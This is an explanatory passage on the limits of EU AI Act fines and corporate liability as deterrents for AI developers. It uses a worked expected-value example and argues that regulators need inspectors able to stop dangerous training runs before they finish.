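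The EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the developer of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine is €3 billion. If such a company would gain €1 billion by breaking a rule, that fine deters it when it thinks the chance of having to pay is more than one in three. If it would gain €5 billion, even a certain fine would not be enough to deter it. The fines also apply only to breaches of the Act, which doesn't require developers to pause when a rival does.

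Larger fines would help, but a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a reckless training run has a 1% chance of causing €10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is then €100 billion. If the company is worth €1 trillion and would lose everything in a disaster, its own expected loss is only €10 billion, so it would go ahead for a gain of €20 billion, even though the expected damage is five times as large. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but he agrees that liability alone won't make them safe.

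The threat of a fine cannot deter a disaster that would leave no one able to collect it. The law can still penalize earlier acts, such as hiding a training run or skipping a safety test. But if that threat fails to deter the company, a penalty afterwards cannot repair the damage. A regulator would have to stop the run before it finished, which requires inspectors who can recognize a dangerous run and officials willing to act on the findings.
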